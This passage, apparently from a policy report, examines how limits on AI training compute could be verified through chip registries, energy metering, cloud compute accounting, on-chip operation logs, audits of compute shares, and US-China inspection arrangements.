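Chips are the easiest unit to trace because few companies make them. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A registry could track each chip by serial number from the factory to its owner, and inspectors could check a sample of the chips in a data centre against the registry.

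A registry can be accurate to within 1% and still miss enough chips for a very large training run. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by late 2025. If a registry lost track of 1% of them, the missing 30,000 could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The registry would also miss chips that a country makes for itself unless inspectors could visit its factories. A chip count is therefore good evidence that a country is roughly within a cap of several million chips, but it is poor evidence that the country has no secret cluster of 30,000.

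Satellite images and grid connections give the approximate size of a large data centre, and a meter measures its energy use. To convert energy into operations, an inspector also needs to know the chip model and how hard the chips were working. At the same precision and utilisation, 100 gigawatt-hours is enough for about 1.0 × 10^26 operations on H100s or 1.6 × 10^26 on B300s. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) points out that a chip draws far more power when it is working than when it is idle, but the increase isn't proportional to the operations it performs, so a meter is better at detecting idle chips than at measuring how much work busy chips do.

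To verify peak performance, an inspector needs to know the number of chips and the model of each, and can then look up each model's TPP. Most of the remaining error comes from confusing versions of the same chip, such as the B300s rated at 54,000 and 60,000. A mixed fleet is harder to assess from a distance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the filing names Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as chip suppliers but gives neither the proportions nor the gigawatts. An investor can't work out Anthropic's peak performance from the filing, though a regulator with a registry could.

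### What cloud providers can measure

Many AI developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already keep detailed records. Heim and colleagues describe two versions of "compute accounting", their proposal that these companies use their records to estimate how much compute each customer has used.

The theoretical version uses billing information. The provider multiplies the peak speed of the customer's chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Providers already hold this information, and customers can hardly alter it. The empirical version uses hardware measurements, such as readings from counters inside the chips, memory traffic, and data passing between servers. Some providers already collect these measurements to keep their clusters running well.

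Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could carry out 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation, the estimate is 1.03 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. If the counters show that utilisation was 35%, the total is 9.0 × 10^24, just below it. The bill also doesn't record the precision used, and the theoretical maximum doubles at 8 bits.

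Providers can still rule out most customers from their bills alone, without knowing what they used the chips for. A customer that rents fewer than 1,900 H100s for a month can't reach 10^25 operations on them, even at full 8-bit speed. Regulators should choose such cut-offs carefully. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Calculated from the H100's 16-bit peak speed, with the same utilisation, about 38,000 would be enough, so a regulator that looked only at customers with 60,000 chips would overlook some that could cross the threshold.

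Telling training from inference is the weak point in verification. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to stand out because they used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between servers and little traffic to the internet. They cite a study in which software identified AI workloads from hardware data with 95% accuracy, but that software was distinguishing between ten model designs, not between training and inference. They add that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware, so workloads in real data centres would probably be harder to identify.

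They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs that their owners should have reported. Software with 95% accuracy would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 other jobs. About one flag in 27 would be correct, and every flag would need a follow-up investigation.

Reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from inference since 2024, because much of it looks like inference. Misclassifying work can also cause a larger error than misestimating utilisation. If a data centre reports a fifth of its work as training and the rest turns out to be training too, the true total is five times the reported one. Heim and colleagues list deliberate disguise of workloads as an unsolved problem. They propose that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, then check the declarations against hardware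 data and investigate unclear cases.

Cloud accounting also depends on trust in the provider. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so their records aren't independent evidence about their own models. Rival states may not find a company that both would allow to see so much.

### Chips that count their own operations

One way to reduce the need for a trusted provider is to have the chips keep the count. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose adding a small processor to each AI chip to monitor its work, inside a casing that shows signs of tampering. In their most secure design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a point that this processor controls. The count would work as follows:

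1. The chip restarts, which clears its memory. The processor opens a new session with its own identification number and sets the count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor adds up its operations, using the chip's internal counters, the code it runs or its power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its log. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a separate count for each.
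4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, for example as a finished model, the processor can attach a signed certificate with the full log.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the same work from being counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, the log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes chips exchange in training.

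This method defines training compute as all work that could have influenced the model, which is closer to Aguirre's causal graph than to the European Commission's rules. It would include the repeated steps that the Commission lets developers leave out, but it could miss some failed attempts to generate synthetic data that the Commission counts, because a chip passes on its log only when it sends its results. Text from outside the cluster arrives without a log, so an auditor would have to inspect it and certify that people wrote it. Otherwise the count would omit the compute used by any model that wrote it.

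The main attraction is that a developer could prove a run stayed below a limit without showing anyone its code, data or model. But most of the system had not been built when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Nvidia's early version of secure computing, which could have supported a simpler software-based check, worked on a single server but not across several. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the casing would take 2 to 10 person-years to develop, the processor design 10 to 40, and the software for describing and checking workloads about 24. They put the cost of a major outside effort at $10 million to $100 million.

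Getting the hardware into data centres would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers began in December 2026, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network cards of existing chips could be quicker, though probably less secure.

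*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which needs no mutually trusted chips. Devices record the data that passes between servers, and the inspecting side has parts of the work repeated to see whether the results match. The design is still only a proposal.

Any automatic system will also raise false alarms. If each of a million monitored chips caused one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would receive about 270 a day. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a cheat could pass off real violations as faults if inspectors dismissed such alarms, while treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm until they could attribute it to error or intent.

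### Auditing a company's shares

According to Lifland, an auditor must check both that the company used its known compute as it reported and that it has no hidden compute.

A chip count helps an auditor check whether a company's log of chip use is complete. Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 32 million, including idle time, the company has to explain the other 1.6 million. The auditor needs a reliable inventory of chips for this check but doesn't have to look at any individual job.

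Checking how the company used its known compute is harder, because the categories depend on the purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, staff use of coding agents and a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference. Only some of this work advances capabilities, and readings from a power meter or operation counter don't show which. An auditor would have to read the code, datasets and transcripts for a sample of jobs and speak to the people who ran them.

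Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. They base this estimate on argument rather than on experience with real audits. How much the error matters depends on whether it is 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of the reported figure. In the first case, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities research could be using 21%. In the second, it could be using at most 15.9%. If the 6% refers to all compute, the error for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

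Dean and Larsen expect a public report with legal penalties to improve checking inside the company too, since the chief executive and board would want to be sure their statements weren't false. Financial filings are already a rough example of such reporting. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that, of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. These are shares of spending, not chip-hours, and they don't separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

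### Effective compute and METR's redacted report

An evaluator checking a figure for effective compute would need the training compute of each model, the results of experiments with older methods at several sizes, and test scores for new models, including unreleased ones. METR's November report on Anthropic gives the best indication so far of what such access can achieve. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed researchers and saw data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

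METR measured the speed of progress rather than effective compute, but it needed much of the same evidence. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR's highest plausible figure was more than twice its lowest.

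METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so an inspector who counted only training operations would have missed it. Testing only released models would also have missed part of it. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, though METR published a table of key evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the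 redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

This is a reasonable argument for withholding evidence from the public, but the same concern is the main difficulty for a treaty based on effective compute. A rival government would be reluctant to accept an American evaluator's multiplier without seeing the evidence, and that evidence would help it train better models.

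A treaty that limited research into better algorithms would need further checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible mechanisms and discusses how much they depend on the compute needed for experiments.

### Verification between the United States and China

The US and China have started to talk about AI, but not yet about inspections. In September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange in a new dialogue on risks and benefits was due by November. A channel for reporting incidents doesn't give either government a way to count the other's compute.

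Their domestic institutions also differ. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of services offered to the public, but the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a company while it develops a model, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. The paper predicts that several overlapping arrangements will emerge over at least one or two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

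*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. It considers three complementary approaches: oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

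Sources differ on how much new technology an agreement needs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could simply work inside frontier companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. Inspections could begin soon and would provide evidence for every unit, including effective compute, but they would give each government a close view of the other's best algorithms. They seem plausible only if both governments fear AI more than they fear losing their lead.

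*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, describes a less intrusive scheme. The parties would install simple verification devices in data centres and build one data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse the results without exposing secrets. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre and start research programmes on verification.

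### The trade-off between relevance and checkability

The next table compares the units by the evidence an outsider could realistically get.

| Unit | Main evidence | Exactness | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, registry, inspections | High for recorded chips | Low | Methods exist; needs a shared registry |
| Gigawatts | Meters, satellite images | High for power; rough for computation | Low | Ready |
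| Dollars | Invoices, audited accounts | High for spending; within a factor of two or more for hardware | Low to moderate | Ready |
| Peak performance | Chip count and models | High once the parties agree on a precision | Low | Same as for chips |
| Chip-hours | Billing and scheduling records | High | Moderate | Ready for rented chips |
| Operations | Billing records or hardware counters | Within a factor of about three from bills; better from counters | Moderate to high | Partly ready in clouds; on-chip logs are years away |
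| Share of compute | Job logs and an auditor | About 6% error, by its designers' estimate | High | Proposed |
| Effective compute | Unpublished experiments and test scores | Within a factor of two at best | Very high | One-off evaluations only |

The units most closely related to capability are generally the hardest to check. Chips are physical objects that pass through factories and customs, while effective compute depends on what researchers have learned. Capability itself is a partial exception, because anyone can test a released model directly. But those tests come too late for a limit that has to apply before training, and they don't cover unreleased models.

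Parties could combine a cap on hardware, which is easy to check, with a finer limit on how the hardware is used. Scher and colleagues take this approach in MIRI's draft, which sets limits measured in operations and verifies them by tracking chips and checking their use. Lifland likewise wants auditors to verify both a company's inventory and its allocation.

The hardware cap limits how large an undetected violation can be. Suppose an agreement allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations, and the checks on use fail completely. In 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 60% utilisation, a party with 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out at most about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the limit. A party with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could carry out 8.9 × 10^27, or 89 times the limit. Better checks on use would reduce the chance of such a violation but not its possible size.

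Pairing the two limits has drawbacks. A hardware cap, unlike a limit on training, also restricts the chips that serve customers, and the parties would have two numbers to negotiate and revise. Pairing also doesn't address better algorithms, since both limits count only physical computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that indirect monitoring is hard to make robust against an adversary because algorithms are improving and developers are getting better at training across distant sites. If a hardware cap proved too burdensome, the parties could declare and verify their chips without limiting the number. An auditor would still have a total to compare with the logs, but a company with a very large fleet could do much more before anyone noticed.
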